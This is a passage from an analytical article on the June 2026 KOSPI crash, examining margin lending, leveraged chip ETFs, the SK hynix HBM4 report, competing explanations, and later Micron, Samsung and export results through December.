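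Total margin loans peaked at 38.63 trillion won on 24 June, one day after the crash. Brokerages lend the money when a purchase settles, two trading days after the trade, so the peak may reflect shares that individuals bought at Monday's record prices rather than borrowing to buy the fall.

There is firmer evidence that some buyers on Tuesday bought more than they could pay for. The value of shares that individuals had bought but not paid for on time rose from 1.21 trillion won on 19 June to 2.07 trillion on 25 June, when payment for Tuesday's purchases was due. The second figure comes from Financial News' *38 Trillion Won in Margin Debt Returns* (2026), which misprints it as 206.88 billion but correctly puts the total above 2 trillion in its opening lines.

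By 26 June margin loans had fallen to 37.76 trillion won, with KOSDAQ stocks accounting for about nine-tenths of the drop since 19 June. Loans on KOSPI stocks fell only from 29.40 trillion won to 29.33 trillion. So people who had borrowed to buy large companies mostly kept their shares, or other borrowers replaced them. Those who had borrowed to buy smaller companies cut back, which is consistent with the KOSDAQ flows on the 23rd.

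Seoul still had plenty of possible buyers, contrary to what the theory of a crowded trade suggests, but they were not willing to buy at anything close to Monday's prices. Individuals had 129.4 trillion won in cash on deposit for buying shares, and their record purchases on 23 June came to less than a tenth of that. Some brokerages, however, had little room left to lend. KB Securities restricted purchases on margin from 17 June to stay within the legal limit on credit.

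### Losses and new purchases in the leveraged funds

Individuals held about 92% of the single-stock leveraged funds. The sixteen funds lost an average of 25.05% on 23 June, according to Financial News' *‘Samsung Electronics and SK hynix leveraged ETF’ plunges 25%* (2026), slightly more than twice the fall in Samsung Electronics and SK hynix shares. The funds' assets had reached 14 trillion won by mid-June. On that total, the loss would be about 3.5 trillion won, including about 3.2 trillion for individuals.

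Holders of these funds can lose money even if the stock recovers completely. After its 12.47% fall, SK hynix needed to rise 14.25% to return to Monday's price. A fund that doubled both moves would fall 24.94% and then rise 28.5%, leaving it 3.6% below where it started. The loss grows the longer the stock swings up and down.

Many buyers did not intend to hold that long. From their launch on 27 May to 22 June, the funds' average daily trading was 122.5% of the units in existence, compared with 30.2% for older leveraged index ETFs and under 1% for the two stocks. In their first month, the funds' trading was equivalent to 19.1% of all trading on the KOSPI. Because ownership changed so quickly, the people who lost money on Tuesday had often not owned the funds during the rise.

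Individuals bought more of the funds during the crash. Their largest net ETF purchases that day included 638.6 billion won of one SK hynix fund, 365.6 billion of another and 135.1 billion of a Samsung Electronics fund, according to Financial News. They also bought 425.5 billion won of KODEX Leverage, which targets twice the return of an index. Such purchases lead funds and their brokerages to buy more exposure to the stocks, so they offset part of the selling that the funds had to do as prices fell.

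The three single-stock funds took in 1.14 trillion won, about 8% of what all sixteen funds had held the week before. Individuals therefore ended 23 June with more of the crowded stocks than they started with, and some of their new holdings gave them double exposure.

### The hedge funds that sold in July

In September 2026 the Bank of Korea reported to parliament on why the KOSPI had swung so violently between January and July. It cited the weight of chip stocks in the index, foreign selling and domestic borrowing, as well as overseas hedge funds that had built large leveraged positions in Korean chipmakers and closed them during a much steeper fall in July. It gave the example of Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund specialising in AI. According to Hedgeweek, the bank said the fund had reportedly used leverage of up to four times in its positions in memory-chip companies worldwide.

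These leveraged funds make crowding in June more plausible, because they add a group of holders who could not afford a large loss. At four times leverage, a 12.5% fall in the shares wipes out half of an investor's own money. But the funds' positions do little to identify who sold on 23 June. If the funds closed their positions in July, they still held much of them on the evening of the crash. Zhang's *韩国央行警告* describes the funds as both building and closing the positions during the July fall, in which case some of the positions did not yet exist on 23 June.

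Individuals' borrowing also fell mainly after June. *The Stock Market Is Scary* (Kwon, 2026) reports that margin loans stood at 27.44 trillion won on 3 August, about 11 trillion below the June peak and almost exactly their level at New Year. They had fallen by less than 1 trillion won from the peak by 26 June.

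## The news and explanations given that day

Foreign and institutional investors were net sellers on 23 June, but the flow figures don't show why they sold. Within hours, journalists and analysts pointed to a Korean press report about SK hynix, heavy borrowing to pay for AI, expected rises in US interest rates, a setback for Korea with the index company MSCI, and nervousness before Micron's results.

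News can explain the fall only if investors could have known it before prices began to slide at about 9:20 in Seoul. It should also have been new, because share prices usually reflect old news already, and it should fit the pattern of losses. Memory makers fell most in both countries, and the losses spread to nearly every industry in Seoul but stayed mostly within technology in New York.

### The report about SK hynix

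On Tuesday morning in New York, CNBC and Bloomberg both wrote that traders were pointing to a Korean report that SK hynix was slowing its expansion of AI memory. The report came from Chosun Biz, a Korean business news outlet. Awesome Capital's *Korean Article That Sent Memory Stocks Tumbling And Sparked A Global Selloff* (2026), a repost of an article from the American financial blog ZeroHedge, includes the report's full text in English.

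Chosun Biz reported that SK hynix was delaying the conversion of some production lines from HBM3E, used in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, to HBM4, used in its Rubin processors. The company wanted to sell more ordinary DRAM, whose operating margin was already more than 15 percentage points higher than HBM's. Daishin Securities, a brokerage, thought the margin on ordinary DRAM could reach a theoretical peak of 90% within the year. HBM already brought in over 40% of SK hynix's revenue, and Chosun Biz's sources saw no need for the company to rush to increase that share.

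The alarming part was that an unnamed official "familiar with SK Hynix" told Chosun Biz that production forecasts for Nvidia's Rubin were "also trending downward", and that SK hynix therefore had no reason to hurry towards HBM4. The official gave no figures or cause for the decline.

Chosun Biz seems to have published the report when the Korean market opened or shortly before. ZeroHedge wrote that it had flagged the article early on Monday evening, New York time, just as Korean stocks were at a new high, so investors could have read the report before the slide began.

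Clear bad news about a company usually moves its shares within minutes, but the KOSPI took more than two hours to fall about 5%, and it lost roughly as much again by the close. Investors may have needed time to work out what the report meant, or the report may have started a fall that other selling then continued.

### How much of it was new

Most of the information in the report was at least two months old. On 15 April, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) cited a ZDNet report that SK hynix would cut its HBM4 shipments for the year by 20 to 30% because Nvidia had delayed Rubin. TrendForce itself expected Rubin to make up 22% of Nvidia's shipments of high-end processors in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 29%. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had mentioned the higher margin on ordinary DRAM during an earnings call in March.

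DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, had also reported that SK hynix was moving the start of HBM4 mass production from the end of the second quarter to the third. According to Digital Today, SK hynix responded on an earnings call that HBM4 was on schedule.

Investors had a further warning on 18 June, when 송 and 박 (2026), analysts at the brokerage iM Securities, discussed whether Nvidia might halve the memory in Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027 as a larger version of the chip. If Nvidia went back from four processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) to two, each chip would need 8 stacks of HBM instead of 16. They said Nvidia might do this because such a large package is under mechanical stress and because 16 layers of memory are difficult to stack. SK hynix shares still rose that day.

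The rally had continued after the April report of a cut, with the KOSPI passing 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000. On 23 June, Chosun Biz added the delay in converting production lines and a suggestion, apparently from someone close to the company, that Rubin forecasts were still falling. Investors who had treated the April delay as a single postponement had some reason to worry about a second one. But the news was small compared with the reaction to it, unless investors took it as a sign of something larger.

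### Weak demand or scarce DRAM

In *The Memory Misread*, a newsletter article on the fall, Yohandi describes the pessimistic view before arguing against it. In this view, HBM goes only into AI processors, so orders for it track demand for AI hardware. The market leader would slow down its most important product only if it expected weaker orders, and if it had seen a peak, Samsung and Micron would soon see it too.

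ZeroHedge added that demand might weaken because server racks built around Rubin had become extremely expensive, mainly due to memory prices, and the cost was reducing the hyperscalers' margins. By this account, the memory shortage that made SK hynix so profitable was also discouraging its customers from buying the systems that needed its best product.

On the optimistic reading, SK hynix could slow its expansion of HBM to make far more ordinary DRAM, which was then earning a higher margin. Makers sell HBM on long contracts with prices fixed for the year, Yohandi explains, while the price of ordinary DRAM changes often. In a shortage, ordinary DRAM becomes more profitable first, even if customers want HBM just as badly. HBM also uses about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as DDR5, the standard server DRAM. SK hynix had already signed a three-year contract to supply Microsoft with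 DDR5.

The two readings differ most over why the Rubin forecasts were falling. The pessimists were right if hyperscalers wanted fewer Rubin systems, but if Nvidia could not get the systems ready on time, the orders were only late. In April TrendForce had blamed the time needed to test HBM4, a change in networking parts, higher power use and the need for better liquid cooling. It expected Blackwell to fill the gap, with its share of Nvidia's high-end shipments rising from 61% to 71%. Those shares don't show whether total shipments were shrinking, but the causes TrendForce gave were all on the supply side.

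TrendForce's shipment forecasts are better evidence. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026), also from 23 June, cuts the estimate of SK hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion and raises Samsung's from 3.5 billion to 4 billion. These two changes cancel out, and the forecast for Micron falls only slightly. TrendForce would hardly have raised its forecast for Samsung if Nvidia had needed much less HBM4.

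Those figures also suggest a less flattering explanation for SK hynix's slowdown. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), issued the same day, attributes the delay to problems synchronising the memory's interface, which pushed mass production into the third quarter. Samsung had passed Nvidia's tests first and begun shipping, and SK hynix then moved capacity to ordinary DRAM. Chosun Biz's source was close to SK hynix, and a company that is late with a product has reason to describe the delay as a choice. Both accounts may be partly true, since a delay costs less when the idle capacity can make something more profitable.

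Other evidence from June is mixed. On a visit to South Korea on 5 June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the three memory makers that "all three are qualified and producing", according to The Herald Business. His statement is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's account of SK hynix, and he had an interest in customers believing that Rubin was on track. The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026) reported on 8 June that the company had ordered machines from Hanmi Semiconductor. SK hynix would probably not have ordered them if it expected HBM4 demand to collapse, but the order was worth only about 0.1% of its first-quarter operating profit.

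On balance, the report was poor evidence of weak AI demand. In October, SK hynix said customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, which also suggests that demand was not weak (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*). But investors on 23 June could have misread the report and sold because of it. Looking at which shares fell can help show whether they did.

| Reading of the report | Share moves it would lead one to expect | Moves on 23 June |
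|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI hardware is weakening | Nvidia falls about as much as the memory makers | Nvidia −4.1%, Micron −13.2% |
| Ordinary DRAM is more profitable | Memory makers hold steady, and Hanmi, which makes HBM machines, falls | SK hynix −12.5%, Hanmi −14.4% |
| SK hynix is losing ground to Samsung | SK hynix falls much further than Samsung | SK hynix −12.5%, Samsung −12.3% |

None of the three readings fits well. The pessimistic one fits best, because memory profits swing more with demand than Nvidia's do. The optimistic reading could also be bad for memory makers. If SK hynix made more ordinary DRAM, the shortage that all three memory makers depended on would end sooner. That would explain why Samsung and Micron fell about as far as SK hynix, but not why Sandisk, which makes flash storage rather than DRAM, fell 13.6%.

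Samsung's fall is especially hard to explain by the report alone. Its HBM4 revenue had just passed $1 billion, four months after mass production began, and Chosun Biz expected Samsung to gain from SK hynix's slowdown. At 9:25 that morning, as the market was turning, Financial News (2026) published a story forecasting a sharp rise in HBM shipments the following year.

The timing of the losses gives the report some support. At about 14:20, SK hynix's loss was 2.5 percentage points larger than Samsung's, as one would expect after bad news about SK hynix, but by the close the gap was under 0.2 points. SK hynix may also have fallen faster only because it had risen more that year. The report may well explain part of the fall before the halt, but the late selling of Samsung probably had another cause.

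SK hynix lost about 260 trillion won of market value on Tuesday, roughly $170 billion. Shipping half a billion fewer gigabits of HBM4 in one year could not directly cost the company anywhere near that much. Samsung, by comparison, had taken four months to earn its first $1 billion in HBM4 revenue. If the report caused the fall, it did so by making investors doubt the whole memory boom, and investors who already thought prices were too high would have been more easily persuaded.

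### Borrowing for AI and the SpaceX bonds

American reports emphasised debt more. Hyperscalers had begun to borrow heavily to build data centres, and The Star named concern about this borrowing as one reason for the sell-off. A company that borrows to buy servers, rather than paying for them out of profit, depends on its lenders and may order fewer chips if they refuse or charge more.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, announced a bond sale that week, just weeks after listing on the stock market. Its shares had lost more than $600 billion in value since the previous Wednesday, according to Chauhan. Investors had just bought new shares in the company, so another request for money could reasonably make them wonder how much AI would cost.

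The timing is evidence against the bond sale having caused the chip sell-off. SpaceX shares fell sharply on Monday, when American chip stocks closed at a record, and rose 1% on Tuesday, when chip stocks plunged. If the same worry about AI borrowing had caused both declines, they should have happened together. A bond sale also gives the borrower more money to spend on chips in the short run.

Doubts about AI spending in general fit Tuesday's losses in New York better. Oracle, Vertiv and GE Vernova fell along with the chipmakers, while Microsoft gained. But these doubts had built up over months, and the companies' borrowing was public. Bae and Lim (2026) write in *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling* that doubts about the returns on AI investment "resurfaced" as companies raised large sums. They do not explain why the doubts resurfaced on Tuesday morning in Seoul.

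The fall in Alphabet's shares on Monday was the closest thing to a new signal from the companies that pay for AI, but investors did not respond by selling chip stocks in New York that day or Korean shares at Tuesday's opening.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates reduce the present value of profits expected years from now, so they tend to hurt expensive technology shares. They also raise the cost of borrowing for data centres. By 23 June traders were increasingly betting that the US Federal Reserve, under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, would raise rates twice by December. Two weeks earlier they had expected a single quarter-point rise.

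Investors thus knew about the risk before the fall, and it had grown gradually. Over roughly those two weeks, as traders came to expect a second rise, the KOSPI gained 22%, from 7,484.41 on 8 June to 9,114.55 on 22 June. Korean chip stocks had not fallen in response as expectations changed.

The pattern of losses also does not fit the explanation that investors expected higher interest rates. Government bond yields fell slightly on Tuesday. Chauhan reports that shares in the software companies Workday and Salesforce rose, although such shares usually fall when investors expect higher rates.

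### MSCI's watchlist

MSCI compiles share indexes that many international funds follow, and it classes Korea as an emerging market. A place on its watchlist for developed markets would have made Korea a candidate for promotion in a later year. Bae and Lim list Korea's absence from the watchlist among the causes of the fall. 卜's *SK海力士“降速”，三星“狂奔”，HBM4霸主之争进入新阶段*, also written that evening, mentions only reports that Korea would be left out. Investors may therefore have been trading on a forecast or a leak.

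Disappointment over MSCI could explain why losses in Seoul were so widespread. Funds that follow developed-market indexes would have bought Korea's large companies in every industry, so investors who had bought in anticipation would have held Hyundai Motor as well as SK hynix. This could also explain why large companies had heavier losses than small ones.

MSCI's decision not to promote Korea left it in the emerging-market index, so no fund that followed the index had to sell. Nor would the decision have given investors in New York a reason to sell Micron or Sandisk. It could have added a little to the selling in Seoul, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of a tenth of the market's value.

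Yohandi names another local worry, a proposed tax on unrealised share gains. Such a tax would fall mainly on Korean investors, and Korean individuals were the ones buying on the KOSPI that day.

### Waiting for Micron

Micron was due to report results after the New York close on Wednesday. It had forecast a gross margin of 81% for the quarter, up from a record 75%. Expectations were so high that even excellent results might disappoint, and investors with large gains had a reason to sell some shares beforehand.

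Nerves about Micron's results fit the heavy losses among memory makers on both sides of the Pacific. They can explain why investors were ready to sell on bad news and why few funds wanted to buy a falling memory stock two days before the results. But they do not fit the timing very well, because everyone had known the date for some time and SK hynix had risen for eight sessions in a row as it approached. They also do not explain the losses at Korean carmakers and builders.

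Hana Securities, a Korean brokerage, had given investors another reason to be nervous. 卜 recounts that a Hana analyst warned that SK hynix's overtaking of Samsung by market value might mark the top of the market. The analyst compared SK hynix to Cisco, the network equipment maker that briefly became the most valuable company in the S&P 500 at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. Most other analysts thought the comparison was poor. SK hynix overtook Samsung on Monday, the day before the crash, so the warning was timely, but it contained no new information about either company's business.

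### Where the analysts disagreed

Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities saw the sell-off as a short-term correction after too much money had gone into chip shares, and thought foreign investors' profit-taking had made it worse. Han told Jun that it was difficult to blame the wider economy because oil prices, the ten-year US government bond yield and the dollar had hardly changed.

Han's case against economic causes is strong, and the later session in New York supported it. "Profit-taking" is a weaker explanation. The shares had risen so far that almost anyone who sold them took a profit, whether they were rebalancing a portfolio or had lost faith in AI. The term therefore doesn't explain why many more investors wanted to sell on Tuesday than on Monday.

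In New York, Ross Mayfield, an investment strategist at the brokerage Baird, similarly told Reuters that the trade was "highly concentrated and flow-driven" and therefore vulnerable to small changes in sentiment. If so, a minor piece of news such as the Chosun Biz report could have triggered a large sell-off. His explanation is also consistent with Goldman Sachs' figures on hedge funds' record holdings.

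Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt, disagreed, saying that recent news about AI raised questions about "all the spending that's being done" and about the expansion of chipmaking capacity. Lauren Hyslop, an investment manager at Mattioli Woods, blamed interest rates and the amount of capital that the next phase of AI would require. Hyslop's point about capital is close to Martin's, but bond yields give little support to the interest-rate explanation.

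Mayfield and Martin disagree about whether investors had changed their minds about AI or only wanted to own less of it. The losses in New York fit either view, since the companies that would suffer from lower AI spending were also the ones investors had bought most heavily. The fall in Seoul is easier to judge because Hyundai Motor lost 12%, which doubts about data-centre spending do not explain very well. Han and Mayfield therefore better explain the breadth and size of the Korean fall, though Martin may still be right about what started it.

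Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, contradicted Han the next morning. In Financial News' *Nothing Has Changed Except Sentiment* (2026), Kim attributed SK hynix's fall to economic factors, including possible US rate rises, and to MSCI. Kim argued that the company's business was improving, as customers were getting only about half the memory they wanted and HBM prices were likely to more than double in 2027. Kim also kept a "buy" rating on SK hynix and a target price 49% above Tuesday's close. An analyst who recommends a stock has an obvious reason to attribute its fall to causes outside the company.

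### Why these explanations are weak evidence

Market journalists have to explain a large fall within hours, and there is always some bad news to choose from. A test of their explanations would be to look at days when the same news was public and prices did not fall. June had several such days, as the reported cuts to HBM4, the prospect of higher rates and the hyperscalers' debts were all public while the KOSPI climbed to its record.

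Explanations also get reused. On 8 June the KOSPI fell 8.29%, and Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, gave the end of the chip boom and higher interest rates as the main worries. Two weeks later the index had regained the loss and risen nearly a thousand points further. If those worries caused the fall, investors set them aside within two weeks.

None of the analysts could see who was placing the orders or why. The traders who told CNBC and Bloomberg about the SK hynix report spoke after the Korean market had closed, when they already knew how far it had fallen. But people trade on an explanation once it is widely accepted, so the report may have lowered Micron's price in New York more than it had lowered SK hynix's in Seoul.

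A same-day account may also identify what started a fall without explaining its size. News that would normally lower SK hynix's share price by 3% could lower it far more if the first losses forced leveraged funds and other investors to sell. The financial regulator's remarks about leveraged funds on Monday were another explanation given in headlines.

Shares in both big chipmakers rebounded on Wednesday morning, though Micron had not yet reported its results, SK hynix's HBM4 was still late, and traders still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

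## What company results later showed about chip demand

Micron published its results after the New York close on Wednesday 24 June, about a day and a half after the Korean market's fall ended. Investors could then compare the fear of weakening demand for AI chips with a memory maker's actual sales.

Some investors feared that customers were already ordering fewer chips. Others expected orders to continue for now but doubted that customers would ever earn back what they spent on data centres. An investor could also be confident about both and still think SK hynix shares were too expensive after rising 340% in under six months. Chipmakers' results are good evidence about orders but poor evidence about whether customers will earn back their spending. Quarterly reports also can't settle whether the shares were too expensive, because that depends on how long the profits last.

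### Micron's results on 24 June

Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.46 billion for the three months to 28 May, up from $23.86 billion in the previous quarter and $9.30 billion a year earlier. Analysts had expected $35.69 billion (Investing.com, *Chip stocks surge premarket on Micron’s record quarter*, 2026), so revenue was 16% above their forecast. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) uses a different average of forecasts and puts the gap at 13.7%. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 84.9%, compared with Micron's forecast of 81%.

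The quarter ended almost four weeks before the crash, so these sales could not reflect any change in customers' plans in June. Micron's forecast for June to August is more useful, because its managers knew about the June orders when they made it. They expected revenue of about $50 billion, compared with the $44 billion analysts expected, and a margin of about 86%. A wave of cancellations would probably have lowered that forecast.

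On its earnings call, Micron also announced 16 supply agreements, typically running to the end of 2030, under which customers must pay for an agreed volume whether or not they take it. At the lowest prices the contracts allow, 14 of the agreements are worth about $100 billion. Customers pledged $22 billion in support of the agreements, and Ansari and Garg estimate that about $18 billion of this was in cash deposits. These commitments suggest that the customers did not expect to need less memory the next year.

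The agreements are weaker evidence about prices. The largest ones set a minimum price, but they also cap the price of existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026. Micron thus gave up further price rises on those sales in exchange for protection against a fall. The agreements covered only about a fifth of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash storage.

Micron shares rose 15.7% on Thursday 25 June and Sandisk rose 22%, according to CommBank's *Wall St split as slide in big tech hits Nasdaq* (2026). Micron's rise was enough on its own to reverse Tuesday's 13.2% loss, which required a 15.2% gain. But the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained only 3.2% after losing 7.9% on Tuesday. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet all fell, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.46% because investors were still worried about who would pay for AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meet Micron, the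 under-the-radar chipmaker that just reported a 346% sales surge*, credits Micron's results with helping to steady markets after the sell-off. That is a fair description of memory stocks, but much less so of the companies that buy the memory.

### Much higher prices, few more chips

Micron's revenue grew by $17.6 billion in one quarter, while its cost of goods sold grew by only $0.3 billion, so about 98% of the extra revenue was gross profit. If Micron had shipped many more chips, its costs should have risen much more. Ansari and Garg report that Micron's average DRAM price rose by slightly more than 60% from one quarter to the next, and its flash price by about 80%.

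The results are therefore strong evidence of a shortage. Customers wanted more memory than the makers could supply and paid far higher prices to get it. But profits that come from higher prices can disappear when prices fall, even if makers keep selling more chips. Micron's gross margin was 39% only a year earlier.

The shortage had spread well beyond AI. Micron's unit for phones and personal computers earned a gross margin of 87%, compared with 83% at its cloud memory unit, although data centres still brought in 61% of the company's revenue.

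High prices also hurt buyers. Apple shares fell 6.1% on 25 June after the company went ahead with planned price rises on iPads and MacBooks. Server makers had begun to economise on memory. Micron raised its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from the low double digits to the high teens, whereas pessimists in June had feared that customers would want fewer servers. But it estimated that customers could build the extra machines only because they put a little less memory in each.

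Micron's next results, released on 30 September, beat expectations again. The table combines its June figures with those in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) and 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026).

| Micron's quarter | Revenue | Analysts' estimate | Growth on previous quarter | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | $41.46bn | $35.69bn | 74% | 84.9% |
| June to August | $54.23bn | $50.97bn | 31% | 87.0% |
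| September to November (forecast) | $60–63bn | $57.02bn | 13% at the midpoint | about 86.25% |

Micron's revenue in the quarter that included the 23 June crash was $4 billion above the company's own forecast. Anyone who sold the stock that day because they expected Micron's sales to fall that summer was wrong.

Growth was slowing quickly, though, from 74% to 31% and then to a forecast 13%, and Micron expected its margin to fall slightly. This is consistent with memory prices still rising, but by less each quarter. In June Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to improve gradually in 2028. By the autumn, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), the company expected supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

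### HBM4 and Rubin after June

The Korean report that unsettled investors on 23 June suggested that production forecasts for Nvidia's Rubin processors were falling. Micron's figures are a partial check on this, because Micron also makes HBM4 for Rubin. It began shipping memory for the platform in March, according to S&P Global (2026), and customers had reserved all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. On 24 June Micron reported that it was shipping HBM4 in high volume, that it had sold more than $1 billion of it, and that production was growing about twice as fast as it had for the previous generation.

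Rubin was clearly going ahead, but it is harder to infer from these figures how many Rubin systems Nvidia would build. Micron was the smallest of the three HBM suppliers, and it may have received some of its orders because SK hynix was late. A billion dollars was also small for a company with $25 billion in data-centre revenue in a single quarter.

Contracts for the following year are better evidence of demand. By 30 September Micron had sold most of the HBM it would make in 2027, at much higher prices, and 박 reports that Micron expected the gap in profit between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow. HBM makers could not have raised prices so much if the buyers of AI processors had been cutting back. In October SK hynix said that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply, which also suggests that buyers were not cutting back.

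The narrowing gap also supports the milder reading of the Korean report, that SK hynix slowed down because ordinary DRAM paid better. If customers were then willing to pay much more for HBM, they still wanted it.

### Samsung's results and the selling on 7 July

Samsung Electronics reported its results on Tuesday 7 July, two weeks after the crash. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026) calls them a "blowout", but chip stocks fell in Asia and then in New York, where Micron lost 4.7%, Sandisk 7.3% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index 4.65%.

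Analysts had been raising their estimates of Samsung's quarterly profit since before the crash, so the share price already reflected a good result. Zachary Hill, head of portfolio management at Horizon Investments, told Reuters that expectations had become "almost impossible to beat". Reuters also mentioned a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was designing its own AI chip. Such a chip would mainly threaten processor makers, since it would still need memory.

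SK hynix's New York share listing, planned for that Friday, may have added to the selling pressure. In *Here's what happened after 17 other one-day plunges in semiconductor stocks*, Goldstein puts the offering at about $30 billion. Some investors probably sold other memory stocks to free up money for it, though the size of that effect is a guess.

The selling after Samsung's strong results suggests that investors believed the figures but thought share prices already assumed such profits would continue for years. If they had mainly been worried about current chip sales, the results should have reassured them, as Micron's had in June.

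Two days later the Bank of Korea told a parliamentary committee that analysts were still raising their earnings forecasts for chip companies and that a lasting fall in Korean share prices was unlikely, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea*. The central bank expected the chip market to keep growing for a considerable time. The market did keep growing, but Korean shares fell for months.

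### Korean chip exports

Unlike company forecasts, export figures count goods that have already left the country, and they cover Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together. In August South Korea's exports were 68.7% higher than a year earlier, and chips' share of the total had risen from 25.9% to 47.5%, according to Financial News' *Only Semiconductors Are Booming, While Domestic Demand Is Slumping* (2026). These figures imply that chip exports had roughly tripled.

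Chip exports rose even faster in the autumn. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*, reports that chip exports in November were 264.9% higher than a year earlier and made up 51.8% of a record $121.6 billion in total exports. That works out at about $63 billion of chips, compared with about $17 billion in November 2025. Chip exports were above $50 billion for the third month in a row.

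As with Micron's revenue, much of the increase came from higher prices. The figures also don't distinguish chips already running in data centres from those in warehouses. But they do rule out a collapse in orders during the five months after the crash, when buyers were paying Korean chipmakers more than ever.

### Who pays for the chips

Micron's revenue is a cost to its customers, so record revenue can't show that AI spending will earn a return. High enough memory prices would make a return less likely.

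The Bank of Korea estimated in September that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle accounted for 75% of the world's AI investment in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). It expected growth in that investment to peak before the year ended. The research firm Gartner forecast that growth in spending on AI infrastructure would slow from 61% in 2026 to 19% in 2028. Bloomberg Intelligence forecast a sharper slowdown for the largest American and Chinese technology companies, from 95% to 13% over the same period.

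Under Gartner's forecast, spending would still rise in 2028, but by fewer dollars than in 2026. If spending was 100 in 2025, growth of 61% would add 61 in 2026. If the growth rate in 2027 falls between Gartner's two rates, growth of 19% would add between 36 and 49 in 2028. TrendForce expected significant new memory capacity from the second half of 2028, and Micron planned to open a second new plant in Idaho late that year. The shortage could therefore end, and memory prices fall, while the hyperscalers were still spending more every year. An investor could have feared this in June without expecting orders to drop.

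The Bank of Korea was also uneasy about how customers paid. Large technology companies had issued more bonds since late 2025, and for some of them the cost of insuring against a default had risen. Suppliers such as Nvidia were financing sales of their own processors to customers short of cash, which reminded the central bank of the dot-com boom. A sale is weaker evidence of demand when the supplier lends the money, because the supplier may not get paid if the customer's AI business fails.

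The revenue of companies that sell AI services is more direct evidence on returns than memory makers' results. On 4 December the KOSPI fell 5.01% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was running below the company's internal target because its latest model was selling slowly. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) quotes Seo Sang-young, an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities, who thought investors feared the shortfall's effect on data-centre investment and long-term demand for AI. Missing an internal target for one quarter does not prove that data centres will lose money, since the target may have been very ambitious.

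### The KOSPI from June to December

By the close on 25 June, the KOSPI had regained 726 of the 911 points it lost on 23 June, reaching 8,930.30. Jun (2026), in *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*, attributes the rebound to Micron's results and to news of SK hynix's American listing. Micron's results could have contributed only to the gain on 25 June, because the company reported them after trading in Seoul ended on 24 June.

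On Friday 26 June the index fell 5.81%, and losses during the day triggered another circuit breaker. SK hynix lost 8.36% and Samsung Electronics 5.29%, a day after investors had welcomed Micron's forecast. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities again blamed profit-taking. The index still ended the week 2.5% above Tuesday's close.

| Date | KOSPI close | Change from the record of 22 June |
|---|---|---|
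| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −10.0% |
| 25 June | 8,930.30 | −2.0% |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | −7.7% |
| 27 July | 6,755.75 | −25.9% |
| 9 November | 5,018.85 | −44.9% |
| 20 November | 4,869.96 | −46.6% |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | −39.5% |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −42.5% |

July was much worse for shareholders than 23 June. On 27 July the KOSPI fell as low as 6,557.39 during the day before recovering (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings*). Chip stocks swung because ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese DRAM maker, had just listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. A stronger Chinese competitor could lower memory prices by adding supply, even if demand stays high.

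The KOSPI then lost more than 11% in the first week of November. *KOSPI barely holds 5000, fails to regain momentum* (Park, 2026) links that fall to fears of tighter US regulation of AI after the Democrats won the midterm elections. On 17 November the index closed below 5,000 for the first time since 2 February. *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months* (Lee, 2026) reports that investors were worried about Nvidia's leadership and new US controls on remote access to advanced chips.

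Three days later the KOSPI closed at 4,869.96, its lowest since 20 January. Lee (2026), in *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low*, attributes the fall to doubts about the returns on AI investment. Taiwan's main index fell 6.23% the same day. The KOSPI was by then 46% below its high, according to The Bull's *KOSPI Index Down 46% From Highs, 5,000 Fails To Hold* (2026), even though Korea's exports set a record that month.

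The index rose for six days and closed at 5,518.27 on 3 December, its first close above 5,500 in a month, according to *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026). The rise slowed on 2 December because investors were waiting for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify to the US Senate. *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (Park, 2026) mentions reports that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of AI chips to China. The report about OpenAI then erased, in one day, about 43% of the index's recovery from the November low. The index fell to 5,241.55, which was 36% below its close on the day of the crash but still up 24% on the year.

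### Were the shares too expensive in June?

Chip shares sold for far less in November than at their June record, although the chipmakers' sales had grown since. That makes the June prices look too high, but the comparison is imperfect. Investors may have been too pessimistic in November, and some of what worried them, such as the result of the American elections, could not have been known in June.

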